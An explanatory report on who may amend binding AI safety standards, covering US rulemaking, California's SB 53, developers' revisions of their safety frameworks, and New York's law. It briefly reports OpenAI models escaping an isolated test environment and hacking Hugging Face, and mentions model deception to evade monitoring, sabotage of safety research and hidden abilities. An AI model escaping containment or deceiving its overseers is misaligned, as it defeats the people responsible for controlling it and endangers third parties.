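# How binding AI safety standards are changed: who may amend them and how the public is consulted

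## How AI safety requirements become binding and how they are changed

AI safety standards set out how developers must test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, what they must do when a test finds one, and what they must report. Governments in the United States, the European Union, China and South Korea now attach legal consequences to some of these standards. The statutes behind them rarely contain much technical detail. Legislators leave that to regulations, official guidance, industry standards, codes of practice and developers' own safety documents, all of which are easier to change than a statute.

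A *binding requirement* is a rule whose breach can bring a penalty, an order or loss of market access. The *operative text* is the document that sets out what a developer must do, whether or not that document is a law. The requirement and the operative text are often in different documents, and whoever controls the operative text can change what the law requires in practice.

Cybench is a public test of hacking ability made up of 40 exercises from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately weak software to retrieve a hidden string of text. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, ran 35 of the exercises ten times each on its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which solved them all every time. The company concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and pointed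 to CyberGym as a better measure. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 out of 1 on it.

By 1 September Anthropic had also retired CyberGym because of saturation, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Scores had come too close to the maximum to be useful. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, and this one instead gives results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 real vulnerabilities that a model must turn into working attacks.

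Anthropic could make both swaps by itself because no law named either test. Suppose a law had required every developer to run Cybench before release and to restrict access to any model that solved more than 90 per cent of it. The rule would apply to Mythos Preview and every stronger model after it, but the scores would not distinguish between them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, reports that this happened with many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Models were already scoring near the maximum, so the tests did not show how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. Somebody would have to replace the test in the law, and who that is depends on where the lawmakers put it.

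### Where the test could sit

If a statute names Cybench, only the legislature can remove it. Congress seldom writes at that level of detail. In *Defining "Frontier AI"*, a guide for the Institute for Law & AI, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) explain that Congress usually defines the key terms and leaves an agency to set the precise ones by regulation. A regulation binds developers much as a statute does, but the agency can amend it without going back to Congress.

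The agency might instead write "adequate cyber testing" into the regulation and name Cybench in guidance, an official statement of how an authority reads or will apply the law. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n*, a 2015 Supreme Court case, explains that an agency's interpretation of a law does not carry the force of law, so the agency need not invite public comment on it. The agency could therefore change the test by publishing new guidance. A developer could also argue that some other test satisfies the regulation, though few companies would want to dispute this with their regulator.

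Outside government, the test could appear in a consensus standard, a technical document that a private or semi-public committee writes under rules on openness, balance, voting and appeal. Such a standard is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. The European Union also has a code of practice, which providers of general-purpose AI models may sign and follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

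A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic uses one document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to show how it meets both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code. The framework defines two tiers of cyber risk. A model in the upper tier can conduct cyber operations "completely and autonomously", using new attack methods of its own. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but said the model was getting closer to the upper one. Anthropic itself defined the tiers, chose the tests and decided which tier the model belonged in.

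### Notice and comment, step by step

American federal agencies change regulations by notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and answers the important ones before finalising the rule. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946 sets out this procedure. Agencies can skip the public steps in some cases, such as emergencies, but replacing Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, in a regulation would require them by default.

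Congress authorises a rule, an agency drafts it, and other parts of the executive branch review the draft before the public sees it (Dudley, 2021, *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process*). The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, runs this review and repeats it before the agency issues the final rule. *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, uses official figures to put a typical review at roughly two and a half months.

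The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the rule, and either its terms or a description of the issues. It must also include a summary, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Anyone interested may then submit data, views or arguments. The Act sets no minimum comment period, but agencies typically allow at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). Layne (2025), in *How Long Is Long Enough?*, objects that this discretion lets agencies use procedures that do not meaningfully engage the public.

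Comments matter because, as the Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n*, an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". If the agency proposed ExploitGym as the new test, for example, a commenter might point out that, according to Anthropic's card, the model being tested in the company's runs also judged whether an attack had used the intended flaw. The agency could keep the proposal or change it, but it could not ignore the point. The Act does not quite state this duty, as a commentator for the Yale Journal on Regulation notes. Lower courts developed it over decades as part of asking whether a rule was reasonable, and Levin, writing for the *Yale Law Journal*, credits *Perez* with making it a procedural requirement in its own right.

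In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend enforcement of an air-pollution rule against its challengers during the litigation, because the agency had offered no reasoned response to public comments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a single plan for 23 states and had chosen control measures based on what was cost-effective across all of them. Commenters asked what would happen to that calculation if some states dropped out. In its final rule, the EPA said only that the plan would continue for the remaining states. Court orders then removed 12 of the 23, which accounted for over 70 per cent of the emissions that the plan was meant to address. The justices found that the rule was probably "arbitrary" or "capricious" because the EPA had not properly answered the commenters. Under this test, which courts usually apply,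 a rule must be both reasonable and reasonably explained, so the justices did not need to decide whether the pollution limits were good ones.

A final rule must include a short statement of its basis and purpose, and it normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. GAO gives the delay as 60 days for *major* rules, which include those with the largest economic effects. Congress can reject any rule by passing a joint resolution. The 1946 Act also lets interested persons petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. A security researcher who thought Cybench worthless could file such a petition, but the agency would not have to grant it.

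### Fixed and open references

An agency can include the test in its rule through incorporation by reference instead of writing it out. Bremer (2022), a teaching guide for law schools, explains that the rule identifies a document already published elsewhere, often a private standard. If the Office of the Federal Register approves, the document becomes part of the rule and is legally binding.

With a *fixed reference*, the law names one edition of a document, and that edition stays in force even if the document is later revised. Federal regulations must work this way. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits each incorporation to the approved edition and excludes future revisions, and eCFR, the code's current online version, requires the rule to state the title, date and edition. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warns of confusion when a regulation still refers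 to a standard that is out of date or has been replaced. To adopt a newer edition, the agency has to amend its own rule.

An *open reference* to a document includes its later editions. Congress can write one into a statute, and Van Arsdale and Frazier give the example of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published compendium of medicines. States can also use open references. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies sued by the state's attorney general. As quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it lets a company escape liability if it substantially complies with the "most recent version" of a risk profile for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. When NIST publishes a new edition, the Texas defence changes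 with it, and nobody in Texas has to vote on the change, propose it or answer comments on it. The effect is weaker than it might be because the clause doesn't require companies to follow the profile, and they can also base the defence on other recognised frameworks.

### How long a rule takes, and how long a test lasts

Van Arsdale and Frazier report agency estimates that a federal rule takes from 6 months to over 4 years to make. The Food and Drug Administration's internal average is 3.5 years and the Department of Transportation's is 1.5 years. An older estimate, in the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Following the Yellow Brick Road*, ranges from 1 to 13 years, with an average of about 4.

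Rulemaking looks much faster in newer figures. In early 2026, *Regulatory Velocity*, an unofficial tracker on frtracker.app that is still in beta, matched 100 recent final rules with their proposals and found an average of 206 days from proposal to final rule, with a median of 168.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the tracker counts. It starts counting when the agency publishes the proposal, which leaves out the drafting and the first White House review. Even by that measure, some rules take longer. A Transportation Department rule on the department's own rulemaking procedures was published as a proposal on 16 May 2025 and cleared the White House more than ten months later, on 24 March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves DOT Rulemaking Procedure Final Rule* (2026). The time needed for an agency's first rule on AI testing would likely be closer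 to the older estimates. Replacing one named test with another might be faster, a possibility Van Arsdale and Frazier acknowledge for minor updates.

By comparison, Anthropic published a card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, one for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and a joint card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It also released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in between. That makes at least four releases in 147 days, or one every seven weeks. The count slightly exaggerates how quickly capabilities advanced, since Anthropic said Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5.

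A fairer comparison is with how long a test stays in use. If an agency had read the April card, proposed a rule using CyberGym the same day and moved at the tracker's median speed, it would have issued the final rule on 22 September, three weeks after Anthropic retired CyberGym. The rule would normally have taken effect a month later.

### The case for speed and the case for procedure

The main argument for fast amendment is that safety standards quickly go out of date. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, on evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" that models saturate in months. It also reports that Armadin, a security company, needed four weeks of extra training and human expertise for its AI agents to surpass every public cyber benchmark. The Institute for Law & AI told a California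 working group that the line between covered and uncovered models will also become outdated, covering models that have turned out harmless or missing dangerous ones that need less computing power. It expected legislators to leave out updating mechanisms unless somebody championed them.

Proposals for faster rulemaking differ on how much review and consultation to keep. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes that Congress exempt the licensing of AI models from both White House review and notice and comment, so that rules can keep pace with the technology. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also calls for rapid iteration, but through processes that include many kinds of participant, and it warns against overregulation as well as slowness.

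Changes to safety tests should follow a formal procedure, first because a developer that can lose access to a market over a test score needs to know which test it will face, early enough to prepare. Procedure also lets the agency draw on outside expertise, since the people who know where a test fails mostly work elsewhere. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that capture-the-flag tests may be nearing saturation and that simulated networks with nobody defending them may be next. An agency that replaced Cybench, a capture-the-flag test, with an undefended network without consulting outside experts could need another replacement within the year.

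Accountability is harder to measure. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*, the administrative law professor Thomas McGarity says of skipped comment periods, "What we're losing, to some extent, is just democracy." Courts can strike down a hasty rule, but the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) points out that rules rushed into force can have effects before a judge reviews them.

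Regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to steer the rules that bind them, is a particular worry for AI because so few people can build these tests. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built ExploitGym with collaborators at several institutions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies' involvement was not improper and may well have made the test better. But if such a test became law without a comment period, three companies would have helped write a requirement that binds them, and nobody else would have had a formal chance to object. Comment periods are a partial remedy at best, since the same companies can afford to submit the longest comments.

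The most awkward problem for fast amendment is that a new test, even one that everyone agrees is better, can change which models the law restricts without anyone deciding to change that. The imaginary rule described earlier restricts any model scoring above 90 per cent, so it restricts Mythos Preview, which has a perfect score on Cybench. If an official replaced Cybench with ExploitBench, a harder test built on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and kept the 90 per cent threshold, the rule would not restrict Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as its strongest model yet in cyber capability. Mythos 5.1 achieved a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, or 54 per cent.

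So a new test needs a new pass mark, and setting a pass mark means deciding how much risk the public should bear. The case for formal procedure is strongest for that decision. It is weaker for the choice between two sets of hacking exercises, where delay mostly keeps a useless test in force. A law could require a slow procedure for changing the accepted level of risk and allow a quick one for changing the tests, provided that somebody checks that the quick changes do not alter that level.

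Four questions bring out how any given law handles this:

1. **Who may change the operative text?** It may be a legislature, an agency, a committee or the developer itself, and it is often not the body whose name is on the law.
2. **What triggers a change?** Some texts come with a review date or a duty to keep up with the technology. Others change only when somebody with the power to change them feels like it.
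3. **Whom must they consult?** What counts is a legal duty to hear outsiders and, separately, a duty to answer them. A courtesy consultation can stop at any time.
4. **Who can block or challenge the result?** A court may be able to suspend the new text, a parliament may have a veto, and a committee member may have a right of appeal. For some texts there is nobody.

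## California: safety frameworks that developers write and may rewrite

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose most of what goes into the framework and can rewrite it.

The Act defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training of the same model. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents, but only large ones need a framework.

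### How a company's own document becomes enforceable

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for models that reach them, the use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading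 human control.

A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Suppose a company writes that outside experts will test its safeguards before every release. SB 53 doesn't require such tests, only a description of how the company approaches using third parties. But once the company publishes that commitment, skipping a test is a violation. It could have avoided this obligation by writing that it "may" invite outside experts.

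Many companies write their frameworks in vague terms. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. A promise to consider something would be hard to breach, and Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. The penalty gives companies another reason to be vague, although $1 million is not much for a business with revenue above $500 million.

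The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, or whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### What a developer must do to change its framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so the developer decides whether an update is needed. It must also describe in the framework how it will make revisions, including any events that trigger them. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

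SB 53 has no other rules on amendment. The developer doesn't have to consult the public, the state or outside experts, and no official has to approve the new text. The Act also doesn't give anyone a way to challenge a revision as unreasonable, as the states challenged the EPA's pollution rule in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The developer must give a reason that isn't misleading, but it doesn't have to be a good one. It would probably be enough to say that a safeguard cost too much, if that were true.

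The Act doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer first decides for itself whether it has to publish anything. Federal agencies normally publish a rule before it takes effect, but a Californian developer can apparently change its framework first and publish the new version up to 30 days later. On a literal reading, it could relax a safeguard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the relaxed framework four weeks after that. The Attorney General could reply that the published version still bound the developer on Tuesday, and the Act doesn't settle the question.

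There are decent reasons for such a light procedure. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to keep approving them. A public comment period would be even slower than board approval. The legislature was also trying to solve a narrower problem than bad frameworks. It noted in the Act's findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough for the public to rely on.

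Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argued shortly before the law took effect that it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". That seems a fair summary of the Act's aim, since a company may still abandon a commitment as long as it does so publicly.

### What the state can change

The state has more say over which companies the Act covers than over what those companies must do, but its agencies can only advise on coverage. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It should favour definitions that a developer can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. The definitions it recommends must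 also align with any in federal law, as far as that fits the purposes of the Act.

The recommendations go to the legislature, which must pass a bill to change the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. Changing who is covered therefore requires the full legislative process, while the companies themselves choose the tests and decide how much risk to accept. This is a strange division, because a company's interests and the public's are most likely to differ over how much risk is acceptable.

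The department's task doesn't extend to the definition of a "critical safety incident", the kind of event a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Under the Act, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend, among other things, a definition that includes events like this.

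The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. The document's reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require any report to California. A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to the office. From then on, complying with the federal document counts as complying with the state's reporting rules, and failing to comply with it violates SB 53.

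This could make federal guidance binding in California. If the office designated a guidance document, a developer that had opted in could pay a state penalty for departing from it. The public could normally comment on the designation under California's procedure for state regulations, but would have no say when federal officials rewrote the guidance. The Act does not specify whether a designation covers later editions. The legislature evidently expected the documents to change, because it required the office to revoke a designation once the federal document no longer qualifies.

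The Department of Technology's first recommendations were not yet due in early December 2026. The Office of Emergency Services had few obvious candidates to designate. In September, no federal law yet required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). That left the office only regulations and guidance to consider.

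SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have given California officials much more power. It would have let a state body revise the thresholds for covered models by regulation. An early text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would also have created a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology to review developers' annual certification reports and publish summaries of its findings. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and convened a working group to design a new policy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces the present law to that veto.

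SB 1047 would have let officials raise or lower the computing threshold through a rulemaking, with public comment but without a vote in the legislature. SB 53 returns that decision to elected politicians, which makes changes slower. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a 2025 draft of SB 53 required yearly third-party audits of whether developers were following their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The drafters dropped this requirement from the final Act. New York and Illinois later gave state offices the power to write rules.

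### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the oldest of these frameworks and has an unusually full public history. By July 2026 the company had published nine versions, five of them between 24 February and 8 July. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to log the changes. This deadline is stricter than the 30 days SB 53 allows, but the company can amend that promise too.

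The early revisions show how a company can deal with a lapse by changing the rule. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) listed several ways in which it had fallen short of the first version's wording. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had also replaced the tasks specified for one test without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring. Version 2.0, of October 2024, extended the deadline to six months, to avoid rushed testing, and removed the ambiguity. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is minor. Under SB 53, a lapse like this could bring a penalty if the deadline were in the company's legally required framework, but the Act wouldn't stop the company from extending the deadline afterwards.

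Version 2.2, of May 2025, made a small change to a security standard called ASL-3, a set of protections for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The company explained that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) than through theft by an employee. That may well be right, but the revision took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the standard. Stelling and colleagues suggest that unexplained changes are a particular concern when they come close to a high-stakes release, though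 in this case Anthropic did publish its reasons.

The largest revision came on 24 February 2026, when Version 3.0 replaced Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Version 2.2 described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed this commitment, which many readers had taken as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic also moved some planned safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop state-level hackers from stealing a model, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it promised regular Risk Reports assessing the overall danger from its models, and a public list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments.

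Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

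In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the research organisation GovAI's blog, Williams and Freund said the change weakened future security commitments. They expected it to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to lower their own standards. They also objected that Anthropic still set its own goals and judged its own progress. But they concluded that dropping the pledge openly was better than keeping one the company wouldn't honour. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and since version 2.0 a footnote had allowed it to reduce its safeguards if competitors didn't match them.

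The threshold for automated AI research is a clearer example of what repeated small revisions can do. Models reach it when they can take over so much of the work of building better AI that the company must take extra precautions.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Set a threshold at models able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it required a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. |
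| 10 February 2026 | Judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. |
| 24 February 2026 | Removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, at models able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Dropped the commitment to write the case. |
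| 2 April 2026 | Clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and not doubling researchers' productivity. |
| 8 July 2026 | Clarified that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. |

Anthropic published a plausible reason for each change. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own development, and found this hard to define. Still, every change from 24 February onwards either raised the threshold or ruled out an interpretation under which a model would cross it sooner. The first came two weeks after the company admitted it was struggling to show that its models were below the old threshold. A regulator proposing the same changes would at least have had to respond to people who found the timing suspicious.

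On Anthropic's account, SB 53's amendment rule didn't apply when the company dropped its pause pledge, less than two months after the Act took effect. The pledge was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls its voluntary safety policy and doesn't consider legally enforceable. The company complies with the Act through a different document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic dropped the pledge publicly and explained why at length, but not because SB 53 required it to.

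The Attorney General could contest Anthropic's reading. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Responsible Scaling Policy fairly well. The Act also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them. If Anthropic's reading holds, though, any developer can keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary document and put only those it is confident of keeping in the enforceable one. A developer could do this in good faith, since a company that faced a penalty for every aspirational sentence would probably write fewer of them. The public would still need to check which document a promise is in before relying on it.

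### Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI

Other developers have explained their changes less. In September 2025 Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework with version 3.0. One threshold in version 2.0 concerned AI that substantially accelerated machine-learning research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 uses "historical rates" for the comparison and gives no figure. The company also merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one, and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It had previously committed to updating its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough, through further adversarial testing and revised threat models. Now it "may" update them if monitoring after release suggests a need. The new version also allows the company to justify a release by comparing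 the added risk with that from competitors' models.

Stelling and colleagues lowered several of Google DeepMind's scores because of these changes, for which they found no clear justification. Google presented version 3.0 as strengthening the framework, and the new version did add a threshold for AI that could manipulate people on a large scale.

The same researchers found a similar pattern at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards, and it changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to a statement that "we may notify" them. OpenAI acknowledged in the first version of its Preparedness Framework that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete, and it committed to a team effort to look for new categories. The researchers found that this commitment had since disappeared.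 None of the 12 companies scored above 10 per cent on this criterion in the newer texts.

Stelling and colleagues draw only limited conclusions from these comparisons, because a company might have tightened its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or might have learned that an earlier commitment was badly calibrated. Outsiders can't tell which happened without a change log and reasons. Companies' own rules for updating their frameworks don't help much either. Microsoft commits to reviews every six months, and Meta to updates based on how released models behave, while Google DeepMind says only that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review its updates.

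SB 53 would probably have helped here, but Google DeepMind and xAI revised these texts before it took effect. If a large developer deleted a numerical threshold from its enforceable framework today, it would struggle to call the change immaterial, so it would have to publish a justification. Critics could then dispute the company's published reasons, but they couldn't make it restore the threshold.

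### Alleged breaches

The first prominent complaint under SB 53 was about how to interpret a developer's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to the complaint, as reported by Fortune (2026), the model had reached the "high" level, but OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

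OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune (2026), the company had tried to clarify the point in the safety report it published with the model, explaining that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks.

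Much like a government agency issuing guidance, OpenAI left the binding text unchanged and announced how it interpreted that text. It did so in the safety report for the model whose release depended on that interpretation. If the company was right, it had no modification to justify, but if the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had relaxed a requirement through the report. SB 53 doesn't define when an interpretation becomes a modification, and the Midas Project can't ask a court to decide, because only the Attorney General may sue. No enforcement action appears to have followed.

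On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company misled the public and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, as part of what the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) lists the grounds for the lawsuit as public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both come from law that is older and more general than SB 53, which the article doesn't mention.

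The older law could give the state more than SB 53's penalty of at most $1 million per violation. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If he wins, a court could impose safety measures that the company never wrote into its framework. OpenAI objects that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the safeguards it has strengthened and the technical reports it has published since the attack.

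### Proposals for an outside check

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it argued that the Act should go further. An expert quoted in Fortune (2026) suspected that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Anthropic has asked Congress for a federal transparency law with minimum standards for safety frameworks.

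In September California passed two laws on independent auditing. Under SB 813 the state will set up independent audits that can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and under AB 1405 it will keep a register of AI auditors and set standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An auditor could catch a company breaking its safety framework, but auditing alone doesn't stop the company from weakening the framework first.

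Newsom's executive order of 18 September comes closer to addressing that problem. It speeds up the two audit laws and asks the experts to consider requiring that frameworks be verified under standards that an independent verification organisation considers adequate. Random Lengths News also lists proposals to place such an organisation's staff inside frontier companies and to create an emergency shutoff for frontier models. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the shutoff revives part of SB 1047, though the order doesn't yet require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

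The verification proposal would change who controls a developer's framework. The developer could still draft and revise it, but a revision that fell below the verifier's standards would fail verification. The verifier could also tighten the requirement by raising those standards, so California would need rules on whom the verifier must consult and who can challenge its decisions. The order gave the experts two months to advise, until about 18 November. Making any of their proposals binding on developers would still require a new law.

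## New York and Illinois: state offices that can write rules

New York and Illinois copied most of California's law, including the ten matters that a safety framework must cover. New York added an office that can write regulations. Illinois gave its agency narrower powers, mostly over forms, fees and reporting procedures, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

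### What New York's office may regulate

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The December version banned large developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. She signed a replacement without that ban on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

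The new text has the same thresholds and rule on amending frameworks as California's law but is stricter in places. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost a large developer $3 million.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the Act. It is part of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's banking and insurance regulator. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), DIGIT may adopt regulations to implement the Act "as needed". It may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Read literally, the second power lets the office consider new requirements but does not expressly let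 it impose them. A court would probably read it together with the general power to make regulations.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes this as broad rulemaking authority. It does look broad for reporting, but it's doubtful that it extends to new safety measures. In September 2026 Hochul said that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office could try to do this by requiring every framework to describe how the developer would shut down a model in an emergency, or by requiring every developer to have a working shutdown mechanism.

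The office could probably require the description, because a framework is a published document and an extra item in it is an additional publication requirement. A developer might object that the legislature listed ten items and the office cannot add an eleventh. The office could answer that this reading would leave it few uses for its power over publication.

Requiring the mechanism itself would be much harder to defend, because the Act doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard for the office to implement. New York's courts are also wary of agencies that settle questions the legislature left open. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. The council had wide authority over public health, but legislators had repeatedly considered such restrictions without agreeing on any. An AI developer could make a similar argument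 and add that the legislature removed the Act's one direct limit on releasing dangerous models.

Even under the rule on descriptions, a large developer that published a shutdown plan would have to follow it or face a penalty, as in California. But one with no plan could apparently comply by saying so.

### How New York adopts a regulation

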